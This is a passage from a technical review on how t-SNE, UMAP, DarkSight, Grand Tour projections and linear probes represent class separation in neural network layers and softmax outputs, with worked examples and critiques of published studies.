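Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis published since 2008, the year t-SNE appeared. t-SNE featured in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They divided the papers' uses of the plots into seven tasks and used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suited each task. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, cluster densities, and the separability of classes.

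Most papers used suitable methods for the first three tasks, but far fewer did for the other four. t-SNE had the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use. The pattern was similar among papers published after well-known guides to the two methods appeared. About 44% of all papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost none reported settings such as perplexity.

The review counts a paper as misusing a method if the method doesn't suit the task, so some of these papers may still have reached correct conclusions. Its preference for PCA when judging class separability is debatable. Jeon and colleagues accept that t-SNE shows well how much classes mix, but fault it for exaggerating the distances between them. PCA can understate those distances, as when it merged the ten Gaussian clouds of Arora and colleagues into one. Overlap in a PCA plot therefore doesn't show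 that two classes overlap in the layer.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use such plots in their research. Five had trouble deciding which plot to publish because the results changed so much with the settings, and three of the five admitted they didn't know how to choose the settings properly. Three participants said they used UMAP because they thought a less familiar method might attract criticism from reviewers.

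## t-SNE on hidden, logit and softmax layers compared

The penultimate activations, logits and softmax outputs of one network lead to the same predictions, but t-SNE can plot them differently because each step changes the distances between images. Softmax changes these distances especially unevenly, packing confident outputs into tiny regions around the corners of the simplex and spreading less confident ones along the edges.

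### Nearly identical outputs

Suppose two images have the outputs (0.9990, 0.0005, 0.0005) and (0.9980, 0.0015, 0.0005). These are 0.0014 apart, a thousandth of the distance between two one-hot outputs. t-SNE still spreads them out like any other neighbours, because it sets the kernel width for each point according to how close its neighbours are.

The difference that t-SNE enlarges here may be real. The gap between the top two logits is 7.6 for the first image and 6.5 for the second. If the logits are (7.6, 0, 0) and (7.6, 1.1, 0), the distance between the two images is about a tenth of the distance from the first image to an equally confident image of the second class, at (0, 7.6, 0). For the softmax outputs, the same ratio is about a thousandth.

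If softmax only shrank each class evenly, t-SNE would undo the shrinking and the two plots would look alike. But softmax can also change which images are neighbours. Add a third image, C, that gives the third class a probability of one in a million:

| Image | Softmax output | Logits | Distance from A, softmax | Distance from A, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9990, 0.0005, 0.0005) | (7.6, 0, 0) | – | – |
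| B | (0.9980, 0.0015, 0.0005) | (7.6, 1.1, 0) | 0.0014 | 1.1 |
| C | (0.9990, 0.000999, 0.000001) | (7.6, 0.7, −6.2) | 0.0007 | 6.2 |

A's nearest neighbour is C in the softmax layer and B in the logits. It isn't obvious which is better. C is far from A in the logits only because of a tiny probability, and training barely corrects probabilities that small.

Distances between logits can include differences that don't affect the softmax output. Adding 100 to all three of A's logits leaves its output unchanged but moves A a distance of 173 in logit space. Subtracting each image's average logit from its logits before running t-SNE removes this difference.

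### Why a softmax plot redraws the predictions

Suppose a network gives every image in a sample a top probability of at least 0.99. The softmax outputs of two images are then at most 0.014 apart if the images have the same predicted class, and at least 1.39 apart if they don't. The silhouette score of the outputs, grouped by predicted class, is at least 0.99. As long as each predicted class has clearly more images than the perplexity, nearly all of a point's affinity goes to images with the same prediction, and t-SNE will normally draw a separate group for each predicted class.

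The groups form whether or not the predictions are right. If the network is right 95% of the time, about 5% of the dots are in the wrong group. If it is right half the time, the same groups appear with half the dots in the wrong one. Both plots look perfect when the dots are coloured by predicted class. Colouring them by true class reveals the errors, but the share of odd colours is the error rate, which is easier to compute without a plot.

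A confident error therefore sits well inside the wrong group. MathWorks' MATLAB tutorial *View Network Behavior Using tsne* takes 978 photographs of food in nine classes, retrains a small network on 65% of them and plots the other 35%. One photograph of a hamburger lands close to the middle of the French fries group, and the network classifies it as French fries, probably because there are some at the edge of the picture.

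The tutorial also measures how ambiguous each output is by dividing the second-largest probability by the largest. For the first image above, this ratio is 0.0005. Among the ten most ambiguous food images, with ratios from 0.84 to 0.97, the network's top prediction was correct for three, its second prediction for three, and neither for the other four. A high ratio is a good reason to look at an image, but MathWorks warns that a low ratio doesn't mean the classification is correct.

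The arrangement of the groups is even less informative in the softmax layer. All corners of the simplex are equally far apart, so confident outputs contain almost nothing to place cats nearer to dogs than to trucks. Only images whose probability is split between two classes can pull those groups together, and an accurate, confident network has few such images. According to the tutorial, similar foods such as caesar salad and caprese salad are near each other in this layer, but that can be true only to the extent that the network splits probability between them.

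### The same images from layer to layer

In the tutorial's t-SNE plots, an early pooling layer shows no grouping by class, the last convolutional layer shows some, and the softmax layer shows the most. Grouping commonly increases with depth, but its absence in an early layer depends on the images, since even raw MNIST pixels form groups by digit.

Rauber and colleagues found that later hidden layers separated the classes better in most of the networks they trained. In their perceptron trained on SVHN house numbers, 52.78% of a dot's nearest dots shared its class in the first hidden layer, compared with 67% in the fourth. The hidden layers they compared had equal width, so the number of units couldn't explain the difference. On MNIST, however, the digits were already grouped in the first hidden layer, and few moved to another group after that.

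Comparing t-SNE plots across layers also depends on how each plot is started. With a new random start for each layer, whole groups change places for no reason in the data. Starting each plot from the finished plot of the previous layer keeps the groups in place, but later layers may then look better organised just because t-SNE has had longer to arrange them. Rauber and colleagues instead made one plot of the first layer and started every layer's plot from it.

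Plots from successive stages of training have the same problem. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* follows the softmax outputs of an MNIST classifier that learned to recognise the digit 1 only at the 14th pass over the data and the digit 7 at the 21st. These sudden changes are hard to find in the t-SNE and UMAP plots because even dots whose outputs barely changed move from one plot to the next. The plots still differed noticeably between passes 30, 31 and 32, even though the network had begun to settle.

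In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) followed held-out images through two larger networks, a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on Fashion-MNIST. The plots became more organised with depth, though cats and dogs separated only late in the VGG network. Xu and colleagues' own VGG network also often confused cats and dogs, which accounted for 133 of its 599 test errors on CIFAR-10.

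Hoyt and Owen also reported how accurately a linear probe could classify the images from each layer, and included confusion matrices, which count how often the network mistakes each class for each of the others. These results provide a check on their plots that most layer plots lack. If two groups separate at some layer but the probe's accuracy on those classes hardly changes, the new gap may only mean that more of each image's nearest neighbours now share its class, or that t-SNE happened to arrange the groups differently.

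In Fashion-MNIST, two kinds of bag formed separate groups in earlier layers and merged in deeper ones. Hoyt and Owen concluded that a network can reduce or even forget the structure within a class. The merging supports "reduce", but "forget" needs more evidence, because the two kinds of bag can become each other's neighbours while a flat boundary still separates them. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged CIFAR-10 classes under shared labels, a linear probe could still recover the original classes almost perfectly.

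After softmax, the groups became narrow and bent, probably because most of an image's leftover probability goes to one or two other classes. The outputs of a class then lie close to a few edges of the simplex, and t-SNE tends to draw a nearly one-dimensional set of points as a thin, winding strip. The bends probably mean nothing, because those edges are straight. Some dots in these strips were confident errors, far from the group of their true class.

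Logits can produce rounder groups than hidden layers do. *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery* (2021) plotted CIFAR-10 images using the last convolutional block and the logits of the same network, and found that the logits were spread roughly evenly around the centre of each class. But t-SNE evens out density, so the logits themselves may not be spread this evenly.

To see the shape of the classes more directly, Hoyt and Owen computed directions similar to principal components for each class and projected the activations onto them. The clouds stretched towards the origin instead of shrinking to one point per class, so these networks had not reached full neural collapse, at least on held-out images. This stretching affects the output probabilities because, if the biases are zero, halving the length of a penultimate vector halves every logit gap. With ten classes, an image whose top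 logit leads every other by 8 has a top probability of 0.997, but halfway to the origin the lead is 4 and the probability is 0.86. The classes therefore come closest to one another where the network is least certain, but a t-SNE plot can show a gap there.

### Thirty-eight images between birds and planes

Xu and colleagues tested how much of a classifier's uncertainty a t-SNE plot preserves. They used three networks: LeNet on MNIST (98.23% test accuracy), VGG16 on CIFAR-10 (94.01%) and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 (79.23%). For each, they took 10,000 images that the network had not trained on and ran t-SNE separately on the softmax outputs, the logits and the penultimate activations. They tried perplexities from 2 to 80 and reported the best result for each test, so a poor choice of perplexity probably doesn't explain the failures they found.

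In the CIFAR-10 network, 38 images lay between the bird and plane classes, with the probability passing smoothly from one class to the other. In the softmax layer, such images spread along the edge between the two classes' corners, which is as long as every other edge. In the t-SNE plots, they were piled up in a small area, and the transition was hardly visible. t-SNE evens out density, so it makes sense that 38 images, only 0.4% of the sample, took up little space. A reader could easily conclude from the plots that the network never divides its probability between bird and plane.

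A confusion matrix would not have shown them either. It records 24 mistakes between birds and planes, but an image with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 counts as correct if the larger probability belongs to the right class.

Xu and colleagues also shaded the MNIST dots by the entropy of the output, and confident and uncertain images were mixed throughout the groups in the t-SNE plots. This contradicts the common assumption that dots in the middle of a group are typical and those at the edge doubtful. For the softmax layer, at least, the mixing is probably because the most confident outputs are at the corner, which is the tip of a class's cloud, and nothing in t-SNE's cost function moves the tip to the centre of the plotted group.

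To test neighbourhoods, they measured how much the outputs of neighbouring dots differ:

$$M_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}_k(i)} \mathrm{JSD}(p_i,p_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(i)$ contains the $k$ dots nearest to dot $i$, $p_i$ is the output for image $i$, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical outputs. On MNIST, neighbours in the t-SNE plot of softmax outputs had much more similar outputs than neighbours in the plots of logits or penultimate activations. But t-SNE on softmax outputs is designed to place images with similar outputs close together, which is almost exactly what $M_k$ measures. Two 7s written in different styles may have quite different activations but the same output, and a plot that keeps them apart scores worse for showing a real difference in the layer.

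Xu and colleagues' other test used density as a sign of confidence. They estimated how crowded the plot was around each dot, discarded the images in the emptiest areas, and measured the network's accuracy on the rest. If the empty areas contain the images the network is least sure of, accuracy should rise quickly as more images are discarded. Density was generally a worse guide in the t-SNE plots than in DarkSight, the alternative they designed.

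Their overall grades were:

| Plot | Confidence falls from centre to edge | Layout shows which classes the network confuses | Unusual outputs stand out | Neighbouring dots have similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSight | good | good | good | acceptable |
| t-SNE, softmax outputs | acceptable | bad | bad | good |
| t-SNE, logits | bad | acceptable | acceptable | bad |
| t-SNE, penultimate activations | bad | bad | bad | bad |

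Logits and softmax outputs have nearly opposite grades. Logits keep large differences between confident outputs, which would explain why they do better at layout and unusual outputs. Softmax nearly removes those differences, but outputs split between two classes still differ greatly from confident ones.

The low grades for penultimate activations matter less than they seem to, because all four criteria concern the network's outputs. People often plot a hidden layer to learn something else, such as whether a class contains several kinds of image.

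### DarkSight

DarkSight plots only the outputs. It gives each image a position $y_i$ on the plane and trains a very simple classifier, the student, to reproduce the network's probabilities from that position alone. The positions and the student's parameters $\theta$ change together to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i, s_i)+\mathrm{KL}(s_i,p_i)\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is the student's output at $y_i$ and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure t-SNE uses for its affinities. This is distillation with an unusual twist, since training adjusts the student's inputs as well as its parameters.

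The student places one bell-shaped hill on the plane for each class. To get an image's probability for a class, it multiplies the height of that class's hill at the image's position by the class's overall frequency, then divides by the sum of these products over all classes. Each hill is a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. If its scale is 1, its height at distance $r$ from its centre is proportional to $(1+r^2/2)^{-2}$.

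If DarkSight places the centres of two equally common classes 10 apart, an image at the first centre gets a probability of 0.9996 for the first class. That probability falls to 0.98 a quarter of the way to the second centre, 0.82 four tenths of the way, and 0.5 halfway. In the softmax layer, an output of 0.98 lies only 2% of the way along the edge between the two classes. DarkSight therefore gives mildly uncertain predictions far more room, and their positions show which other class is involved.

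Far from all the centres, the hills have nearly the same height, so the student gives similar probabilities to every class. An image whose output spreads its probability over many classes can fit well there, which helps explain why unusual outputs end up at the edges of the plot. Xu and colleagues show an image of a 2 at the edge of its group. The network gave it probabilities of 0.52 for "2", 0.16 for "0", 0.12 for "9", 0.11 for "3" and 0.08 for "8".

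On CIFAR-10, a curve of dots joined the bird and plane groups, and the probabilities changed smoothly along it from one class to the other. In nearly all runs, the animals were on one side of the plot and the vehicles on the other. Two dimensions were also enough to reproduce most of the network's predictions. The student's top class matched the network's for 99.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.9% of those in the other two collections.

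But matching the top class is easier than matching the full output. The average divergence between the student's and the network's full outputs was 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.383 on CIFAR-100, so the smaller probabilities fit much less well with 100 classes. The plot can also place other groups between those that belong together, and Xu and colleagues suggest plotting a few classes at a time when this happens. Even with ten classes, the plot sometimes separated classes that the network often confuses, or placed classes it seldom confuses side by side. Dots joining adjacent groups were a more reliable sign of confusion than adjacency alone.

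DarkSight can't reveal anything about a hidden layer, because two images with the same output have the same best position, whatever their activations. It also uses the network's confidence without correcting it, so an overconfident network's errors will still appear in the middle of the wrong group. The evidence in its favour comes from its designers, who evaluated it on the four properties they built it to have. They omitted PCA from the comparison after disappointing early results.

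When there are only a few classes, a fixed linear projection is a simpler alternative. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* assigns each class a point on the screen and plots each output at the average of those points, weighted by its probabilities. In the clothing example, this distinguishes outputs split between two kinds of shoe from outputs split among all three, which the UMAP plot did not. The linear plot has the opposite weakness to t-SNE's, since it puts the two outputs from the start of this section in practically the same spot. With ten classes, different mixtures can also land in the same place, so the viewer has to rotate the projection to tell them apart.

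*Class-constrained t-SNE* (Meng, van den Elzen and colleagues, 2023) combines data features and class probabilities in one plot. This addresses a limitation of DarkSight, which uses only the classifier's output.

### Do tight groups mean correct predictions?

According to the MathWorks tutorial, tight groups in a plot of softmax outputs correspond to classes that the network usually classifies correctly. Textbooks still include similar advice. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, teaches readers to check whether a network separates its classes by running t-SNE on the features that enter the classifier.

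Cluster tightness is a poor guide for comparing the layers, because t-SNE largely removes differences in how compact the classes are, and compactness in the softmax layer measures confidence, not accuracy.

The mixture of true colours is more useful. Rauber and colleagues published both the neighbourhood hit of their last-hidden-layer plots and the accuracy of the networks:

| Network and images | Neighbourhood hit | Accuracy |
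|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST test | 98.36% | 99.15% |
| Convolutional, SVHN training | 93.83% | 99.9% |
| Convolutional, SVHN test | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| Perceptron, SVHN training | 71.43% | 81.65% |
| Perceptron, SVHN test | 67% | 77.38% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 test | 53.43% | 78.7% |

The SVHN test accuracies are for the whole test set, while the plots show 2,000 images. The two columns rise and fall together fairly well, so a plot with pure colours usually came from an accurate network. But in every case the network was right more often than the plot would suggest. On CIFAR-10, barely half of a dot's neighbours shared its class, yet the network classified nearly four in five images correctly. Most of its errors were in the muddled centre of the plot, so the plot was still a good guide to where the errors were.

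Other users of t-SNE have noticed this asymmetry. *Photometric Supernova Classification With Machine Learning* (2016) says that classification should be accurate when the classes separate well in a t-SNE plot, but that a good algorithm may still classify data whose classes look mixed. *iGAiVA* (2024) describes such a case in a plot of IT help desk requests and concludes that the model must have learned features that the plot doesn't show.

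Compact class groups in a t-SNE plot can be misleading, because a linear probe on the same layer may still have low accuracy. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) compared networks trained without labels on recordings of hand gestures. One training method, DINO, produced compact t-SNE groups by class but had low probe accuracy. Another method, LeJEPA, produced slightly more dispersed groups, and its probe accuracy was among the best.

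The paper explains that t-SNE is nonlinear and can show structure that a linear classifier can't use. That is possible, but it means the classes can't be as compact and far apart in the layer as they look on the plot. If they were, assigning each recording to the nearest class mean would work, and that rule is a linear classifier. Either t-SNE exaggerated the separation or the probe's training failed to find a good boundary. Accuracy recovered when the researchers trained the whole network on the labels, which is compatible with both explanations.

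In physics, Aurisano and Whitehead (2022) make a stronger assumption in *End-to-end analysis using image classification*, that a successful network should place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. A linear classifier can succeed without this, as the example of the two parallel lines shows.

Researchers used t-SNE to plot 1,024 features per event from a network that sorts particle interactions in NOvA, a neutrino experiment. After looking at sample events, they describe the horizontal axis as running from particle showers to long tracks and the vertical axis as the number of particles. Such gradients can be real, but their directions are arbitrary because t-SNE could equally well have rotated the plot. The researchers' practical suggestions are safer. Tau neutrinos overlap with several other classes, probably because the tau particle can decay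 in different ways, so the researchers propose giving the decay modes separate labels. Retraining the network would show whether this helps.

Rauber and colleagues ran such a test. They guessed that the contrast between light and dark digits, which split each class in their SVHN plots, made the task needlessly hard, so they applied a filter that keeps only the edges in each image and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the perceptron and 0.65 for the convolutional network, and the classes no longer split into two groups. The filter may also have helped in other ways, such as by removing differences in lighting, but the result makes it much more likely that the two groups were real.

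### Recent vision and language models

Researchers now make the same plots for models that aren't conventional classifiers. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) plotted CIFAR-10 images using the last layer of CLIP's image network. Most classes formed separate groups, but dogs, cats, horses and deer partly overlapped. Because CLIP learned from pictures and captions rather than CIFAR-10 labels, the groups are better evidence of general visual knowledge than the same groups in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The overlap doesn't support the paper's suggestion of superposition, because animals that look alike would overlap even in a layer with a separate unit for every feature.

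*HyperDiT* (2026) used t-SNE to plot vectors from successive blocks of an image generator, for 160 images from each of ten ImageNet categories. The vectors for image patches stayed mixed at every depth. The vectors for "registers", extra slots that can collect information about the whole image, started mixed but formed distinct groups in later blocks. The researchers ran k-means, a clustering algorithm, on the vectors before t-SNE, and this step might have sharpened the groups. But k-means alone can't explain the difference, because the patch vectors went through the same procedure.

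In language models, the choice of layer can change what a plot appears to show. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) ran the same problems in several languages through Qwen2-7B-Instruct and plotted all 28 layers. The points grouped by language in the early and late layers and mixed in the middle. The paper concludes that the middle layers represent meaning in a more universal form. The mixing is consistent with this, but a probe might still identify the language in every layer. The evidence would be stronger if each problem's nearest neighbours were its own translations, which a plot coloured by language can't show.

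For most of its plots of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used the block with the highest class separation ratio, a score that needs no classifier. In several cases this was block 0, the start of the network, where true and false statements overlapped heavily on the plot. The paper attributes the high ratio there to the words in the statements rather than their truth. The plots it considers most informative come from the blocks where a probe worked best, such as block 14 in Llama and block 19 in Qwen for one set of questions. Those plots illustrate the probe's result but aren't independent evidence for it, because the layers were chosen for the probe's performance.

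One recent finding seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) used UMAP to plot the final hidden layer of three small language models, GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1B. Confident predictions were inside the groups and ambiguous ones at the borders, as people usually expect. The method, the layer and the kind of model all differ from the MNIST test, so any of them could explain the different result. Uncertain predictions are also much more common in language models, because many words can continue a sentence. The borders between groups may therefore contain too many points for UMAP to shrink these regions until they are no longer visible.

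*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) used 2,088 sets of activations from the layers of 11 language models to test whether a flat boundary separates scientific topics. It left out two-dimensional plots because the usual methods for making them often distort the geometry.

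## Measuring separation in the original space

Measuring the activation vectors directly avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. But measures of separation capture different properties, and they can give conflicting results for the same layer.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe tests whether flat boundaries separate the classes in a layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a copy of the usual final classifier to each layer they studied. They trained only the copy's weights and biases, so the probe didn't change the network. Because the training problem is convex, gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

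They fitted probes to a ResNet-50 already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel of a layer into a single number. The errors are for validation images.

| Blocks | Numbers per image | Probe error, first of these blocks | Probe error, last of these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
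| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Probes on later blocks had more input features, which probably explains part of the fall in error. But the error also fell between blocks of equal width, so the later blocks do make the classes easier to separate.

Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so block 16 can't contain more information about the class than block 13. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can identify the classes, so low accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than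 comparable linear ones.

Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 layers, far too deep for MNIST, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

### Controls for probes

An untrained network can score well on a probe. Alain and Bengio found that in a small convolutional network with random weights, probe error on MNIST test digits fell from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Therefore, 98% probe accuracy on these digits is not evidence that training separated the classes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies of language models in which random features also gave good probe results.

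A probe may also learn the task itself, especially if it has hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

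| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher on random labels, so its real-task accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off inputs during training, did not.

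Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also hide the effect of training. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a baseline with an untrained network in place of ELMo's trained layers. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the baseline, which suggests that the probe on the baseline relied more on recognising individual words.

Critics object that control tasks measure more than the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them by returning the label each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. So control accuracy must also depend on how easily the probe can identify a word from its vector. This makes selectivity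 harder to compare between models, but a large gap between two probes on the same layer is still informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

Control tasks don't transfer directly to images, because they rely on words recurring and a photograph normally appears only once. An image version would need something that recurs, such as a breed. A researcher could assign "cat" or "dog" at random to each breed and check whether a probe learns those labels as easily as the real ones.

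### Neighbours, averages and boundaries

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of images whose nearest neighbours in the layer predict their class correctly. Of the common measures, it is the closest to what t-SNE is designed to show. High accuracy doesn't mean the gaps between classes are wide, since Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets are weakly clustered but have exactly the same nearest neighbours as the originals. Accuracy can also be high for reasons unrelated to the network, as it is on raw MNIST pixels. If the collection contains near-duplicate photographs, they can be each other's nearest neighbours, which raises accuracy even though the classes are no better separated.

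The silhouette score compares average distances instead, so it can be close to zero even when classes are separable, as with the parallel lines. An average over many classes can also hide the pair of interest. If eight classes each have a score of 0.7 and cats and dogs each have 0.05, the overall score is 0.57. The scores for cats and dogs need to be reported separately.

Distance to the decision boundary shows how far an image is from a change of prediction. In the penultimate layer, the distance from $h$ to the boundary between classes $k$ and $j$ is

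$$d = \frac{(w_k-w_j)\cdot h + b_k-b_j}{\|w_k-w_j\|}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 6 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 3, the image is 2 units from the boundary. Doubling the final layer's weights and biases doubles the gap and makes the output more confident, but the distance stays at 2, which removes one cause of overconfidence from the measurement. The distance does depend on the scale of the activations, so it helps to divide it by the standard deviation of the class's activations in the same direction. The sign also matters, because a confident error can be far from the boundary on the wrong side.

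*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* gives an example of softmax output misrepresenting this distance. Li and colleagues altered 89 images of an 8 in small steps until their network classified them as 0 with high confidence. The altered images moved to the corner for 0 in the softmax layer, but in the logits they stayed near the boundary between the two classes and formed a flat sheet separate from the genuine 0s.

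In earlier layers, the network's decision boundary is usually curved, so finding the nearest point on it requires a search. The distance to a probe's flat boundary is easy to compute, but it describes the probe's decision rather than the network's.

### Scores for the plot itself

Other scores measure how faithfully a plot keeps the neighbours in a layer, without using class labels. Trustworthiness falls when dots that are neighbours on the plot weren't neighbours in the data, and continuity falls when neighbours in the data end up apart on the plot. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, use a simpler score, the Jaccard distance between a point's set of neighbours in the data, $A$, and on the plot, $B$:

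$$J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a point's two neighbour sets each contain ten points and share five, they contain 15 different points in total, so $J = 1 - 5/15$, or about 0.67. $J$ is zero when the two sets are identical.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues warn that a single quality score can't show where or why a plot fails. Their program, t-viSNE, displays quality for individual points and regions. It also shows the original density around each point, which t-SNE normally hides. It doesn't check whether groups could have come from random data.

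A good score on these measures doesn't show that the layer separates the classes, since a plot can accurately represent a layer where the classes overlap. It also doesn't show that the gaps in the plot are real, because an impostor dataset with the same order of distances gets the same trustworthiness and continuity scores. A plot with a poor score can still group the classes correctly. In the test by Kobak and Berens, t-SNE lost most of each point's nearest neighbours but still showed the clouds clearly.

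### High accuracy without visible groups

*Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar, 2022) compared t-SNE plots with probes on sentence vectors from the language models BERT and GPT-2. Each vector had 768 numbers, and the probe was a small network with 100 hidden units. The probe classified sentences accurately from some vectors even though their t-SNE plot showed no groups.

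They also compared each probe with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. For ambiguous sentences, the probe scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but the word-count classifier did about as well, so there was little sign that BERT's vectors represent ambiguity. For complex sentences, the probe did better than the word-count classifier, but it may have detected sentence length, because the complex English sentences averaged 24.8 words and the simple ones 14.0.

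From these results, Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that researchers should run a probe before looking for clusters in a plot. They also claim that clear clusters with low classifier accuracy are "impossible with proper optimization". Whether this is true depends on what the clusters correspond to.

The combination is easy to produce when the groups don't match the labels. One of their own plots has two clear groups, each containing both classes. A layer could likewise separate indoor from outdoor photographs while leaving cats and dogs mixed in each group.

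If the groups do match the labels, the claim is mostly right. t-SNE doesn't use labels, so when the dots of each colour gather together, the activations must contain information about the class. A flexible enough classifier with enough examples should find that information, but a linear probe may not. Suppose cats form two tight clusters at opposite corners of a square and dogs form two at the other corners. Every cluster contains only one class, but no straight line puts more than three of the four clusters on the correct side, so a linear classifier's accuracy is at most about 75% if the clusters are equally large.

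An exception is a network that was itself trained on the labels. If it memorised random labels, its training images can form neat groups by label, but a probe's accuracy on held-out images would be at chance.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also show how selecting points can produce groups. They started with sentence vectors that showed no groups by ambiguity when plotted. On these vectors, the probe reached 58%, while word counts reached 66%. They then found the two most distant vectors from opposite classes. From each class, they kept the vectors closest to that class's extreme vector and those farthest from the other class's extreme vector, about half of the data in total. t-SNE then showed two groups that matched the labels. The probe would probably do better on the selected half too, so this doesn't refute their claim. But a reader who saw only the second plot would be badly wrong about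 how well the full set separates.

### Rotating and projecting with the Grand Tour

Linear projections are an alternative for readers who want a picture with simple geometry. The Grand Tour rotates a cloud smoothly through its many dimensions and shows its first two coordinates at each moment, like a film of a spinning object. Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, write the position of point $i$ at time $t$ as

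$$(x_i(t),\,y_i(t)) = X_i\,G_t\,P$$

where $X_i$ is the point's vector, $G_t$ a rotation matrix, and $P$ keeps the first two coordinates. Because the projection is linear, each softmax output lands at the average of the class corners, weighted by its probabilities. An output of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog therefore lands exactly halfway between the cat and dog corners, in every view. t-SNE has no such rule.

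PCA is also linear, but it has no good way to choose two directions for balanced softmax outputs. As in a collapsed layer with ten classes, the outputs vary about equally in nine directions, so the view PCA produces depends on chance variation in the sample. When some classes are more common, PCA favours directions that involve them, which may not be the ones a reader wants to see. The Grand Tour avoids the choice by showing many views in turn.

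Li and colleagues also let the viewer drag the class corners to new positions and keep that linear view fixed while the network trains. The viewer can then easily see the MNIST classifier suddenly learn the digit 1 at epoch 14 and the digit 7 at epoch 21, because the images of each digit move to their corner (an epoch is one pass over the training data). The overall loss went nearly flat around both epochs before falling again, but the reason isn't clear from that curve alone. A separate loss curve for each digit shows the same thing, but someone has to think of plotting it.

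A linear view of clothing images also showed how confusion changed during training. At epochs 5 and 10, some shoes lay near the centre of the triangle formed by sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, so the network was dividing its probability among all three. In later epochs the centre was empty, and the remaining confusion was between pairs of shoe classes, along the edges. Pullovers, coats and shirts were still confused three ways. On CIFAR-10, the linear views showed cats mixed with dogs and airplanes with ships.

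Separate clusters can overlap in a linear view. For example, clusters centred at (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) coincide when seen along the third axis. Li and Scheidegger illustrate this with a Klein bottle, a closed surface that needs four dimensions to avoid crossing itself. Any single three-dimensional view of it shows a crossing that doesn't exist in four dimensions.

In wide layers, even well-separated classes overlap in almost every two-dimensional view. A random two-dimensional view of $d$ dimensions shortens a distance to about $\sqrt{2/d}$ of its length. For example, a flat boundary almost perfectly separates two classes whose means are 10 apart and whose standard deviation is 1 in every direction. In a random view of ten dimensions, the means are typically about 4.5 apart and the classes overlap only a little. In a random view of 1,000 dimensions, the means are about 0.45 apart and the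 classes look completely mixed. Li and Scheidegger first reduce each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP, which makes the tour practical but brings back UMAP's distortions.

A clear straight gap between classes in a linear view is better evidence than overlap, because it corresponds to a flat boundary in the layer. But a viewer who finds the gap by dragging classes apart is in effect fitting a linear classifier by hand. In a wide layer, such a view may exist even for random labels, so the gap counts as evidence only if it persists when held-out points are added.

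### Testing whether a layer separates cats from dogs

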